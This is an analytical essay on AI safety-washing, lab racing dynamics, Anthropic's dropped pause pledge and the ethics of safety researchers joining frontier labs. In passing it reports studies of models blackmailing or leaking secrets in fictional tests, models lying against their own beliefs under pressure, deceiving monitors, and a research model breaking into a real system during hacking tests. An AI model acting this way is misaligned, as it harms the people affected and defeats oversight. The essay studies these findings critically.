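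The link between general knowledge and safety is less clear for AI agents. Wang and colleagues found that models with more general knowledge completed more customer-service tasks, with a correlation of 0.60. The same models were somewhat more likely to blackmail people or leak secrets in fictional scenarios, but that relationship mostly disappeared when the group grew from 21 models to 40. Models with similar knowledge also differed in safety depending on which company made them. This suggests that a company's choices can affect safety separately from its models' capabilities, although the researchers couldn't identify the cause.

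A company can also look safer by choosing a lenient scorer. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (Khan and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) used the scoring systems of five safety benchmarks to score answers to each benchmark's questions. One benchmark's scorer rated 97% of the answers to its own questions unsafe, while another benchmark's scorer rated only 12% of the same answers unsafe. The safest and least safe of the 13 models mostly kept their ranks, but a mid-ranked model built for financial questions moved across nine positions.

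Ren and colleagues had recommended designing tests that don't depend on capability, and Ren then led the work on one. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) separates honesty from accuracy by finding out what a model believes and checking whether it contradicts that belief under pressure. Across 27 models, those trained with more compute tended to be more accurate but less honest (the correlation between compute and honesty was about −0.6). A company that reported only accuracy and called it truthfulness would miss the lower honesty.

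The newer studies therefore support only the narrower claim that many safety benchmarks measure capability. Scores on some others get worse as models improve, and nobody can tell from a benchmark's name which kind it is.

### Methods that make models safer and more capable

Some useful safety methods also make models more capable, so it would be a mistake to dismiss all such methods as safety-washing. The most important example is training on human feedback. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used it on GPT-3. OpenAI hired 40 contractors to write good answers and rank the model's answers. It trained a second model to predict the rankings, then trained GPT-3 to produce answers that the second model scored highly.

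The resulting model, InstructGPT, gave truthful and informative answers on TruthfulQA about twice as often as GPT-3. When people asked for a summary or an answer based on a given text, it made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It produced about 25% fewer toxic answers when told to be respectful, but was no better on two tests of bias. The two models had the same architecture, so these gains didn't come from building a bigger one. The contractors even preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those from GPT-3, which has 175 billion.

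Ren and colleagues don't argue against using such methods, but they say a company should claim a safety advance only if it has made differential progress, meaning that safety improved by more than greater capability would have brought anyway. Suppose that models with a capability score of 60 usually get 70 on a safety test. A company that raises its model's capability from 50 to 60 has made no differential progress if the safety score reaches 70. If the safety score reaches 80, the company can fairly claim credit for 10 points.

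The idea comes from earlier work, including *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022), which recommends measuring a new method's effect on both safety and general capability. The paper points out that a more capable model can avoid some mistakes but also do more damage. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) gives the example of GPT-5, which is more coherent than GPT-2 but can also help design weapons. So a higher safety score doesn't guarantee a lower total risk if the method also made the model much more capable.

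Whether human feedback passes this test depends on what counts as capability. At first, the training made GPT-3 worse on several public benchmarks, including HellaSwag, which is one of the 12 in Ren and colleagues' capability score. Ouyang and colleagues called this loss an "alignment tax" and greatly reduced it by mixing in some of the original training. InstructGPT looks like differential progress on those benchmarks, but it was also a large advance in capability if judged by how useful people found it. Hendrycks and Mazeika, who emphasise usefulness, argue that people prefer smarter models, so training on those preferences "can amount to making models more generally intelligent".

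A researcher who worked on training AI with human feedback (RLHF) at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 defended the method in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. The researcher argued that people need a basic method that works before they can study how it fails, and that others would have developed this one anyway. A critic replied that RLHF had made ChatGPT a success, which brought about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. The researcher estimated that OpenAI would have delayed advanced AI by only one to four weeks if it had never released ChatGPT. Both figures are rough guesses. But the researcher also wrote that work on human feedback is not automatically alignment research, and needs an argument that it addresses important failures.

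Differential progress seems a good rule for what companies may call a safety advance, but not for deciding which work to do. Human feedback made chatbots less likely to mislead or insult people, which was worthwhile even if it also helped companies sell them.

Some results are much less mixed. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that adjusting Llama-3.3-70B's internal activity while it produced an answer raised its honesty on MASK from 54% to 81%. The same model was used throughout, so a bigger model or more pretraining can't explain the gain.

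Hendrycks and Mazeika also proposed that researchers attach a questionnaire, called an X-Risk Sheet, to any paper that claims to reduce existential risk. When Hendrycks mentioned the sheet in reply to Scholl's post, one reader compared it to the safety forms that psychology students fill in just before a deadline. Another worried that it would increase safety-washing by making researchers talk about safety when they had nothing to say. One of Hendrycks's colleagues answered that a specific written claim is at least easier to attack than a vague one, which is also true of claims by companies.

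### Tests for a company's claim

**Does the company state the denominator?** Anthropic's figure of 6% for safety research passes this test because the company said what the total was and what it excluded, so readers can know what the number means even if they disagree with those choices.

**Has the company accepted a cost?** Companies can easily announce safety measures they would have wanted anyway. OpenAI's expanded monitoring passes this test because the company itself is paying for the extra compute, although it accepted this cost only after the break-in at Hugging Face.

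**Could a bad result have stopped the release?** If Rosie Campbell's testimony is right, no finding by OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board could have stopped GPT-4's release in India, because people there were already using the model.

**Does the company publish bad news?** Anthropic did in the summer of 2026, when its models reached real systems during hacking tests. According to The Signal, an AI newsletter, one research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, then stopped when it recognised that the target was real. Anthropic told the three organisations affected, two of which had noticed nothing. It meets this standard because it revealed failures that outsiders might never have discovered. Anthropic mostly blamed the way it ran the tests, and that explanation deserves more caution than the facts it reported.

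**Can outsiders verify it?** Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* says the company regularly updates its methods for detecting misuse, based on how people use its models. Anthropic also runs bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for finding flaws. These can reveal a flaw in a particular safeguard, but not how much misuse the company catches or whether its updates help. The claim about detection therefore fails this test unless an outside evaluator can examine the underlying data.

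## Do safety teams help companies to race?

Safety research can be honest, useful and correctly labelled, and still help a company build dangerous models sooner. A team that stops a chatbot from insulting people makes it safer and also easier to sell. Some critics of the frontier labs therefore go beyond accusing them of safety-washing, and argue that safety teams lend legitimacy to a race to build stronger AI. Without those teams, they say, the race would be slower or governments would restrict it more.

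This charge combines five claims about cause and effect, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Safety teams reassure regulators and the public | Officials or voters who accepted weaker rules because they trusted a lab's safety work |
| They attract staff who would not otherwise work on stronger models | Capability researchers who would have stayed out of the industry if no lab had seemed careful |
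| They make products easier to sell | Customers or investors who chose a lab for its safety record |
| Their findings make models more capable | Safety methods that raised capability, and that others would have found much later |
| "Better us than them" justifies each step | Decisions a lab took only because a less careful rival might get there first |

The claim about capability has the best evidence. Training on human feedback began as a safety technique and made chatbots much more useful. Anthropic gave another example in its 2023 essay, which listed its Constitutional AI method and coding models as early signs that AI was speeding up AI research. But nobody knows how much later other researchers would have found these methods. If they would have found them within a few months, the safety teams brought stronger models forward by at most that long.

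Anthropic hardly disputes that safety can help sell AI. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying the company wanted to show that it is possible to build AI carefully and "succeed commercially". Anthropic also wrote in 2023 that if alignment research made models more valuable, other developers might invest more in such research. The company and its critics therefore mostly agree that safety work can bring commercial benefits, but disagree about whether this is good. There are no public figures on how many customers choose Claude for its safety.

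The blogger Scott Alexander disputes the more cynical charge that the companies' warnings are only advertising. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), he cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company ties. More than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power.

Anthropic's reputation attracts staff. Nolan reports that most of its early employees came from the AI safety community, and many from effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reason to do the most good. Mikhail Samin, who runs the AI Governance and Safety Institute, argues that Anthropic's public statements about safety attract talent as OpenAI's non-profit structure once did.

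The effect on the race depends on what these people would have done otherwise. A capability researcher who would have stayed at a university adds to the race by joining Anthropic, while one who would have joined OpenAI mostly works for a different competitor. Jacob Coxon had worked at OpenAI before he worked on pretraining at Anthropic, so Anthropic's reputation may only have changed which lab employed him. No lab is known to have surveyed its capability researchers about this.

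The evidence on whether safety teams reassure officials is mixed. Six companies agreed to form internal safety teams under the White House accord, so officials evidently see such teams as part of the answer. That does not show that Congress would have passed a binding law without them. Anthropic has tried to reassure legislators. It told Congress in a letter that incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders were the result of a misconfiguration "rather than evidence of misaligned goals". It later walked the letter back, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. But Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at the same company, helped to alarm Congress with a public warning in September.

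The argument "better us than them" appears in Coxon's account of his former colleagues at Anthropic. He described them as "locked in a race to get there first" (Fortune, 2026). After the White House accord, Anthropic said that "you can't do safety from second place". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, later conceded that the company could have handled this better.

A company can use this argument to justify building every new model, because some rival will nearly always look less careful. To rule that out, the company would have to say in advance what would make it stop.

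### Anthropic's defence

Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Several former staff told Nolan that the founders left mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough. Besides arguing that safety research needs frontier models, Anthropic wrote in 2023 that research was not enough without an organisation that could quickly put new safety methods into real systems.

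The essay also said that Anthropic's role would depend on how hard it is to make AI safe. If it is easy, catastrophe is unlikely whatever Anthropic does. If it is moderately hard, Anthropic would find safe ways to train powerful AI and spread them to others. If it is nearly impossible, Anthropic would gather evidence that safety methods cannot prevent disaster and "sound the alarm", so that the world's institutions could stop dangerous AI from being built.

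This is a serious answer to the charge that safety teams lend companies legitimacy. Governments would probably listen to a leading lab that said its own product could not be made safe, because the lab would be giving up so much by saying so. Anthropic said the key sign of this situation would be the failure of its safety techniques, but did not say how much failure would be enough. Some readers of the essay were already sceptical about Anthropic's products. One asked why the company was releasing Claude to the public, since this seemed only to intensify the race, and said that if the purpose was to fund research, Anthropic should say so.

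Amodei defended the strategy again in October 2026, in a reply to Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate. He called it a "race to the top", in which Anthropic builds AI responsibly and so puts pressure on the rest of the industry to do the same. He said this pressure was "hugely more effective" when it came from a company at the frontier. He also listed choices that he said had cost Anthropic commercially, including its support for California's SB 53, strict biological safeguards, a delay to its Mythos model and a refusal to sell to companies based in China.

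There is some evidence that other labs follow Anthropic on safety. OpenAI published its first rulebook on dangerous capabilities in December 2023, three months after Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, and Google DeepMind published one the following May. Sam Altman promised access for outside evaluators on the same day as Amodei. But the British government had also asked the labs for safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, and OpenAI had its own reasons to admit evaluators after the break-in at Hugging Face. The pseudonymous CA23 strongly criticises Anthropic in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (2026), but thinks the company has probably improved some competitors' safety practices.

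A leading company can also lower standards. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (July 2026) described companies that had once broadly prohibited military work and now sought it. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, named Anthropic among them. If rivals copy Anthropic's good practices because it is successful and respected, they can also cite its example when they abandon a promise.

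Anthropic's remaining argument is that the race would go on without it. In 2023 it warned against being so cautious that the most safety-conscious researchers only studied models far behind the frontier. OpenAI and Google would surely continue if Anthropic closed, but they might go more slowly with one fewer strong competitor. Nobody has measured how much of their speed is a response to Anthropic.

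### What safety teams have given the critics

Much of the best public evidence that AI models misbehave comes from employees of the companies that make them. Anthropic's staff produced the 2025 sabotage experiment and the *Agentic Misalignment* study, and the company disclosed that its models had reached real systems during hacking tests.

Campaigners for a slowdown can cite these results without proving that the danger is possible. Outsiders could have reproduced some of the experiments on public models, but could not have studied unreleased models or examined the companies' internal logs. A company with no safety team might look less trustworthy to regulators, but it would give them less evidence to use against it.

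Whether this outweighs any legitimacy the teams provide depends partly on who acts on the findings. If a company publishes evidence of dangerous behaviour and then releases a somewhat improved model on schedule, people may take the publication as proof that the problem is under control. But if the findings lead a government to set limits, the work has slowed the race. In the United States, the first outcome has been more common so far because binding federal rules have stalled.

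### The promise to pause

In its 2023 essay, Anthropic said it planned to make "externally legible commitments" to develop more dangerous models only if it could meet safety standards. These commitments became part of the Responsible Scaling Policy. According to Sarah Myers West, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, a research group that often criticises the industry, Anthropic originally pledged to stop building its tools if it believed their capabilities outstripped its ability to control them.

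Anthropic had promised to slow down or stop unilaterally if it could not give enough assurance about the risks. This promise was the best reply to the complaint that "better us than them" has no stopping point, but the company dropped it in February 2026, in the third version of the policy. Amodei told Calvin that the company needed the change for flexibility.

There is a reasonable case for the change. If Anthropic expected rivals to overtake it during a pause, a promise to pause regardless might not have made the world safer. A promise that its leaders no longer intended to keep would also have misled everyone who relied on it. The company can still choose to slow down, as it did when it delayed pretraining in November.

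But a company makes a binding promise because it may not want to keep it later. Competition was the obvious situation that would tempt Anthropic to carry on, and the policy existed to settle that decision beforehand. Heidy Khlaaf, the AI Now Institute's chief AI scientist, said the company was dropping the "veneer of safety" it had used in its marketing. She also thought its policy had always focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on present harms, such as ordinary chatbot errors.

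In an amended securities filing on 10 November that year, Anthropic said it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones. Its shares began trading nine days later.

### What Anthropic told investors

A company that sells shares to the public must describe its business and risks in a filing, and is legally liable for false statements in it. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan reported.

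Even so, Anthropic's S-1 filing gives less support than one might expect to the idea that the company uses safety to attract investors. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company wanted to claim a grand mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal business. He thought it played down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Perhaps investors like a reputation for care but worry about a company that might give up profit for safety.

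Mowshowitz also found that Anthropic will admit embedded evaluators on its own, but does not otherwise intend to pace development alone and wants any slowdown to apply across the industry. He says it also describes using AI to build better AI as the core of its business plan, and claims that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so.

These statements are consistent if the only acceptable slowdown is one that everyone joins. Anthropic also has a strong interest in not being the only company that slows down. Mowshowitz puts its commitments to buy compute at roughly $800 billion, about twelve years of revenue at the rate of its third quarter, when it took in $16.8 billion. The company expects to grow, but it will have to grow a great deal to use and pay for that many chips.

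Shareholders may not be the main source of pressure on Anthropic to race. *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (McQue, 2026) reported critics' view that the listing would test the company's commitment to safety. But according to Mowshowitz, the founders will largely control Anthropic through a special class of share, and together with employees they can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with a role in the company's governance. Ordinary shareholders would therefore find it hard to stop the founders from slowing down. Customers, chip suppliers and rivals can apply pressure without having votes.

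### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November, the day before the shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signatories accuse Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI first while warning that it could escape human control. They say Anthropic "is not a safe AI company" and urge people to reject its "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good".

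The signatories disagree about almost everything else in AI. They include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Lee Glashow, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and three Fields medallists. Several safety researchers signed, including Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the 2018 paper on debate between AI systems. So did Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Commercial motives can't explain a list this varied, although a few signatories, including Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, run or co-founded AI companies and may have commercial reasons to dislike Anthropic. The list had more than 1,000 names by 24 November, according to the Center's newsletter.

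The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) criticises Anthropic for not living up to its "safety" branding. Constantin's *‘Not a safe AI company’* (2026) lists the Center's three charges: that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI while presenting it to investors as a core advantage, that it weakened its pause commitments in February, and that it lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. The Future of Life Institute condemned Anthropic's race to self-improving AI on the same day.

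The first two charges are well supported. Amodei calls for pacing the frontier, and Mowshowitz's reading of the filing matches the charge about investors. But the signatories' claim that Anthropic weakened its pledges "quietly" seems unfair, since the policy is public and critics discussed the change in the press at the time.

The evidence on lobbying is mixed. Amodei says Anthropic played a key role in passing SB 53 and argued for a stronger version than the one California adopted. But a draft federal bill that Anthropic shared with Congress would have overridden significant parts of state law, and Mowshowitz thought it was not clearly better than passing nothing. Neither example shows what Anthropic's lobbying has done overall.

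Anthropic's spokesperson gave Nolan a general defence of the company in an article published ten days after the statement. The spokesperson said Anthropic remained true to its vision of building AI systems that "put safety and humans at the center" and had tried to create a race to the top.

Both sides could be right, because they judge Anthropic by different standards. Anthropic usually compares itself with its competitors, while the signatories ask whether its conduct is safe enough for what it is building. CA23 considers Anthropic's models obviously better behaved than OpenAI's and still thinks its strategy deeply flawed. Steven Adler, the former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knew believed Anthropic was "the most likely company to get everyone killed". Someone could believe that even of the most careful lab, if they also thought it the most likely to build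 a dangerous system first.

### Did safety researchers speed up scaling at OpenAI?

The critics' historical case begins before Anthropic was founded, and the 2023 essay confirms its outline. In 2019, several of the future founders developed scaling laws, which showed that AI improves predictably with larger models and more data. The same team then led the training of GPT-3.

The journalist Karen Hao's history of OpenAI describes how safety research contributed to the development of GPT-2. In 2017 one of Amodei's teams was teaching a simulated figure to do backflips by asking people which attempts looked better. He wanted to try human feedback on something closer to real human values, and told Hao that this required a language model strong enough for a meaningful conversation about them. GPT-1, which his colleague Alec Radford had built, was too limited, so Amodei and other safety researchers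 joined Radford to train the larger models that led to GPT-2.

Amodei wanted to use 10,000 of Nvidia's most powerful chips at once for GPT-3, at a time when researchers considered a few dozen a large number. Some colleagues argued for scaling more gradually. Hao reports that Amodei thought OpenAI should scale as fast as possible but delay release, to gain lead time over less careful rivals.

OpenAI's lead soon became public. The company let outside developers use GPT-3 from June 2020, and Hao reports that the release revived interest in large language models at Google, Meta and Chinese companies. At DeepMind, Irving had already circulated a memo arguing for scaling up such models, and GPT-3 led the lab to put more resources into the work. Most of these companies fully changed direction only after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

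Safety-minded researchers clearly helped to build the models that started the current race. It is much harder to say how much later the race would have started without Amodei's team. Radford and Ilya Sutskever were also pushing to scale up, and Google had invented the transformer, the design all these models use. But Google had the design and the money and still did not bet on scaling first. Guesses about the delay cannot be tested, and they range from weeks to several years, partly because some people estimate the delay to a product like ChatGPT and others the delay to much more advanced AI.

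### Does racing leave less time for safety?

In *Against racing to AGI*, the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that racing would make AI more dangerous and technical safety research less likely to succeed. They define racing as letting the goal of beating others to artificial general intelligence drive decisions about development. They write mainly about states, but companies face a similar choice.

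A faster race gives safety teams less time to study each generation of models. Suppose a team needs three months to find a problem in a model, test a fix and check the result. If a new generation arrives every six months, the team can do this twice before its results start to go out of date. If the race cuts the gap to three months, the team can do it only once. AI agents may shorten the experiments, but they also shorten the time to the next model.

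Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also give the opposing argument. Safety researchers may learn mostly from more capable models, which they can both study and use as research assistants. If so, slowing AI development also slows safety research, and the extra time is worth less. This argument is close to Anthropic's reason for existing. It probably holds for some research, such as testing whether a frontier model deceives its monitors, and holds less well for research that can be done with smaller models or mathematics.

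They use a payoff table to explain why racing can look sensible even to someone who would prefer that nobody raced. The numbers below are from their paper and show only one side's payoffs. Higher numbers are better.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company holds back | 3 | 0 |
| Company races | 4 | 2 |

The company does better by racing, whatever its rival does. The rival faces the same choice, so both race and get 2 points each, although each would get 3 if both held back. Now suppose that racing also endangers everyone, so that each side loses 2 points if one of them races and 5 if both do (these figures are invented).

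| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company holds back | 3 | −2 |
| Company races | 2 | −3 |

The company now does better by holding back, whatever its rival does. But if the danger when both race subtracts only 3 points, racing against a racing rival gives −1, which is better than the −2 from holding back. The company should then do whatever its rival does, so an agreement between them would be very valuable.

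The right strategy for Anthropic depends on how much danger a second racer adds. Anthropic's strategy assumes that a careful second racer adds little danger or even removes some. Its critics think another strong competitor makes everyone less careful. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that a country can influence whether its opponents race, so it should not treat their choice as fixed. None of these effects has been measured, so people who are confident about the right strategy are usually relying on a guess.

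### The dispute over stopping alone

In November 2026 this argument became a dispute over whether a careful lab should stop even if its rivals do not. Alexander started it with an essay called "Against SURA", his abbreviation for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him using the term for the view that companies and countries worried about alignment must stop whatever others do, and that worried employees should quit even if they work on alignment. He thinks its supporters have no plan for what happens if the race continues.

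Alexander considers working towards a global pause, which he calls Plan A, the best option, though unlikely to succeed. Plan C is everything else. In its main version, the most careful companies get as far ahead as they can, agree among themselves to pause near the most dangerous point, and use their lead to make one system safe. They release it just before less careful companies catch up. Alexander fears that if the careful people leave now, nobody will be able to carry this out.

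A made-up example shows what has to be true for him to be right. Suppose that the chance of a global pause is 20% if careful people stay at the labs, and that if they leave, a pause becomes more likely but a race becomes more dangerous.

| | Plan C fairly promising | Plan C nearly hopeless |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a good outcome after a global pause | 90% | 90% |
| Without a pause, if careful people stay | 60% | 20% |
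| Without a pause, if they leave | 50% | 10% |
| Overall, if they stay | 66% | 34% |
| Chance of a pause that would make leaving equally good | 40% | 30% |

To be worthwhile, leaving would have to double the chance of a pause in the first column, but increase it by only half in the second. People who think alignment is nearly impossible during a race therefore have much more reason to support SURA. Mowshowitz questions another of the assumptions. He thinks reasonable versions of SURA might help even without a pause, in which case careful people could leave without making a race more dangerous.

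He also believes that resignations raise awareness, and Coxon's certainly did. Its effect on legislation is less clear, since much of what followed had other causes. The most important number in the example, the effect on the chance of a pause, is therefore almost entirely a matter of judgement.

Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, argues that Alexander attacked the weakest version of a unilateral pause. Irving proposes that one lab stop capability research on its own terms and resume if the others do not follow. The lab would move its capability staff to alignment and products instead of dismissing them. It would also define the pause to fit its own teams, which is much easier than writing a definition for the whole industry. Alexander's objection that careless labs would overtake careful ones has much less force against this pause, because the lab risks only a limited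 part of its lead.

Irving thinks it is no easier to persuade a company to promise a pause if others join than to persuade it to pause first. To keep a conditional promise, a company has to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals are really slowing down, and companies rarely act on such evidence.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects to Plan C on moral grounds in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). He argues that it amounts to the same behaviour as a crude national race, in which each side reasons that it is the good side and so should get there first. Anyone can reason this way, including people who are wrong about being the good side. He prefers principles that would still work well if everyone followed them, and says he holds his views with only medium confidence.

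According to *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), Alexander answered that his first choice was a mutual pause that included governments, and his second was a pause among the most careful companies. He accepted that the companies might fail to agree. Pace finds this position deeply distasteful, and wrote that Alexander's persistence under so much criticism shows bravery if he is right and poor judgement if he is wrong.

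Plan C also needs a lead, and the leading labs do not seem to have much of one. CA23 expects Anthropic to have less than a month to spend on alignment when the time comes. Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model to improve its successors suggests roughly how much time it now thinks it can spare. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) supposed optimistically that six more generations of Claude would separate the start of rapid self-improvement from dangerously capable AI. At 14 days each, the waits would total 12 weeks. He compared the offer to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 while driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

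Some people don't treat alignment work and slowing AI down as rivals. Herd and cousin_it (2026) began with different answers to the question in their title, *How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?*, and exchanged drafts privately until their positions were much closer.

A limited pause of the kind Irving describes would also test whether the race would go on at the same speed without one of the leading labs. If such a lab stopped capability research for three months while outside evaluators monitored it, its rivals' response would be the first direct evidence on the question. Anthropic's current delay is too small to test this, because it holds up only one training run and research on better methods continues.

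## Should a safety researcher work at a frontier lab?

A person who thinks an organisation is going wrong can leave, or can stay and try to fix it. In *Exit, Voice and Loyalty*, the economist Hirschman (1970) called these responses exit and voice, and studied how they affect each other. In one of his examples, a publicly funded school declines and the parents who care most about education move their children to private schools, so the school loses the people who would have complained most effectively. Hirschman wrote that voice is "fatally weakened" when an organisation's most valuable members leave.

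Managers have more reason to listen to a safety researcher who could quickly get a job at a rival. But the researcher loses that leverage by leaving. The company then has little more to lose by ignoring the complaint, and colleagues who agreed with it have one fewer ally. Researchers whose skills give them this leverage can also leave easily, so a lab may lose its best internal critics first. OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team as soon as both of the team's leaders had left.

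Exit and voice can also work together. Hirschman thought that making a spectacle of leaving came close to using voice. He later described how, in East Germany in 1989, the number of people leaving led others, who wanted to stay, to protest for change. Something similar happened on a much smaller scale when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and two colleagues who stayed at the company publicly backed his warning.

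### A test for one person

A safety team could do harm overall even if one of its members does good, so each researcher's choice needs its own test. The benefit of staying is the risk the researcher removes beyond what a replacement would remove, minus the risk they add by speeding up the lab or making it look safer than it is. Staying is better when that benefit is greater than the good they could do by leaving and speaking out.

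Suppose a researcher's work lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe by 9 in a million, and a replacement's would lower it by 4 in a million, so *d* is 5. Suppose also that leaving and speaking out would lower the chance by 2 in a million. These numbers are invented. The two cases differ only in *c*.

| | *d* | *c* | *d* − *c* | *s* | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The work rarely helps the lab build stronger models | 5 | 1 | 4 | 2 | Stay |
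| The work also brings the next model forward | 5 | 4 | 1 | 2 | Leave |

Nobody can know *d* or *s* precisely, but researchers can look for evidence. They can list the decisions that changed because of their work, ask who else could have done that work, and see what earlier resignations achieved. Nobody has measured *c*, which depends on how fast the lab would have moved without the researcher and how much trust it gained from having them there.

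It could even be negative. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (80,000 Hours, 2023), a guide from a career-advice non-profit, mentions the argument that an unusually responsible company could reduce risk by moving faster than careless ones. A researcher can estimate *d* − *s*, which is 3 in the example, and ask whether *c* might be larger. Two people who agree about everything else can reasonably answer that question differently.

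The test also works for someone who has not yet joined a lab. For them, *s* is the good they would do in the best job available elsewhere, including by saying things a lab would not allow.

### Who would take the job instead?

Far more people want to join the labs' safety teams than the labs can hire, according to *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety*, an essay by a researcher who was about to join one. The next candidate might be almost as good, which would make *d* small.

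80,000 Hours doesn't think this excuses harmful work. An offer is some evidence that the candidate would do the job better than the runner-up, and the labs' high salaries and fast hiring suggest that they are short of talent. Both accounts could be right if labs have many good applicants but few excellent ones. Replaceability also reduces *c*, because a runner-up might speed up the lab just as much. An easily replaced researcher should therefore base the decision mostly on what they could do elsewhere.

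*Several promising software engineers have asked me*, a forum post against joining a frontier lab, argues that no lab has a workable approach to aligning AI smarter than people, and that one more researcher would not improve the odds much. The second point is weaker than it seems, because one person's effect on such a large problem will be small anywhere. The post also warns that a contract might prevent researchers from taking an important discovery outside the company. That is a better reason for caution, because a method that one lab keeps secret protects only that lab's models.

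### Access to models, and influence in a crisis

Besides better models and more chips, a lab offers a shorter route from a result to the system it is meant to improve. *Reasons for and against* points out that an outsider has to hope that someone at the lab reads the work, believes it and uses it. Inside the lab, part of a manager's job is to persuade the people who build the model to use the result, although managers don't always succeed. The shorter route matters more if there is little time left.

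But according to the same essay, most promising safety agendas began outside the frontier labs, which later adopted them. Redwood Research, for example, pioneered AI control, the study of how to use an AI system safely without trusting it. Most researchers who join a lab should expect to work on someone else's agenda. One reader added that lab infrastructure makes bigger experiments possible but small ones more annoying.

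Some people want to be inside a lab in case of a crisis. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* tells frontier-lab employees that they have "rare expertise and influence that may disappear soon". This seems plausible, because a resignation would hurt a company less once AI agents can do more of the work.

Staff have decided the outcome of a crisis before, when most of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave over Sam Altman's dismissal and got it reversed. But safety researchers are only a small part of any lab's staff, and the board that dismissed Altman had several safety-minded members. 80,000 Hours advises that hoping to change a company's culture or decisions probably shouldn't be a big reason for taking a job there. The estimate of *d* should rest mostly on the researcher's ordinary work.

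### Joe Carlsmith's reasons for joining

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation, where he wrote about the risk of AI systems seeking power. In November 2025 he joined Anthropic to help design Claude's character and the written specification for its behaviour. He explained why in *Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025).

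He joined Anthropic because he thought that working there "might be the best way" he could help, and that the chance was good enough to try it. He still put the probability that technology like Anthropic's would destroy humanity's entire future in double digits, and thought no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk. He also believed that neither Anthropic nor anyone else had an adequate plan for building superintelligence.

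Carlsmith argued that frontier labs are unusually well placed to do some useful things, such as studying alarming behaviour in their models and sharing the evidence. He thought Anthropic was unusually likely to do them, and that this outweighed its contribution to the AI race. He felt worse about the industry when he imagined it without Anthropic, but acknowledged that this comparison has to include what Anthropic's staff would otherwise be doing. He was also wary of any argument that relied on Anthropic doing the right thing at crippling commercial cost.

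He thought his work at Anthropic could be worthwhile even if the company did more harm than good. He accepted that someone who joins a harmful institution should expect, as a first approximation, to strengthen whatever it does. Their particular work can outweigh this (in the test's terms, *d* can exceed even a large *c*), but they have to check the case carefully and allow for their own bias.

Carlsmith also raised an objection to his own role, and gave it some weight. Most of the danger from misaligned AI may come from systems that disobey their specification, in which case writing a better specification would not help much. He wrote partly so that people would not mistake his new job for an endorsement of everything Anthropic did. His writing may have reduced *c* a little, but more people probably noticed that a well-known writer on AI risk had joined Anthropic than read his reservations.

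### What a departure tells outsiders

In *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously*, the law professor Salib (2024) argued that the resignations at OpenAI in spring 2024 were themselves evidence that the company had stopped taking safety seriously. He wrote that OpenAI was arguably the best place in the world for researchers worried about AI to work, because it had the best models, excellent colleagues and immense resources. He reasoned that researchers who sincerely believed in the danger would give this up only if the company had clearly abandoned its support for safety work. Salib thought it implausible that their work had simply become obsolete, since Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike could easily have moved to well-paid capability research.

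Leike gave up less than Salib assumed, because he joined Anthropic soon after Salib wrote. His move suggests he thought OpenAI had become a worse place for safety research than Anthropic. Sutskever had another reason to leave, because he had helped fire Altman.

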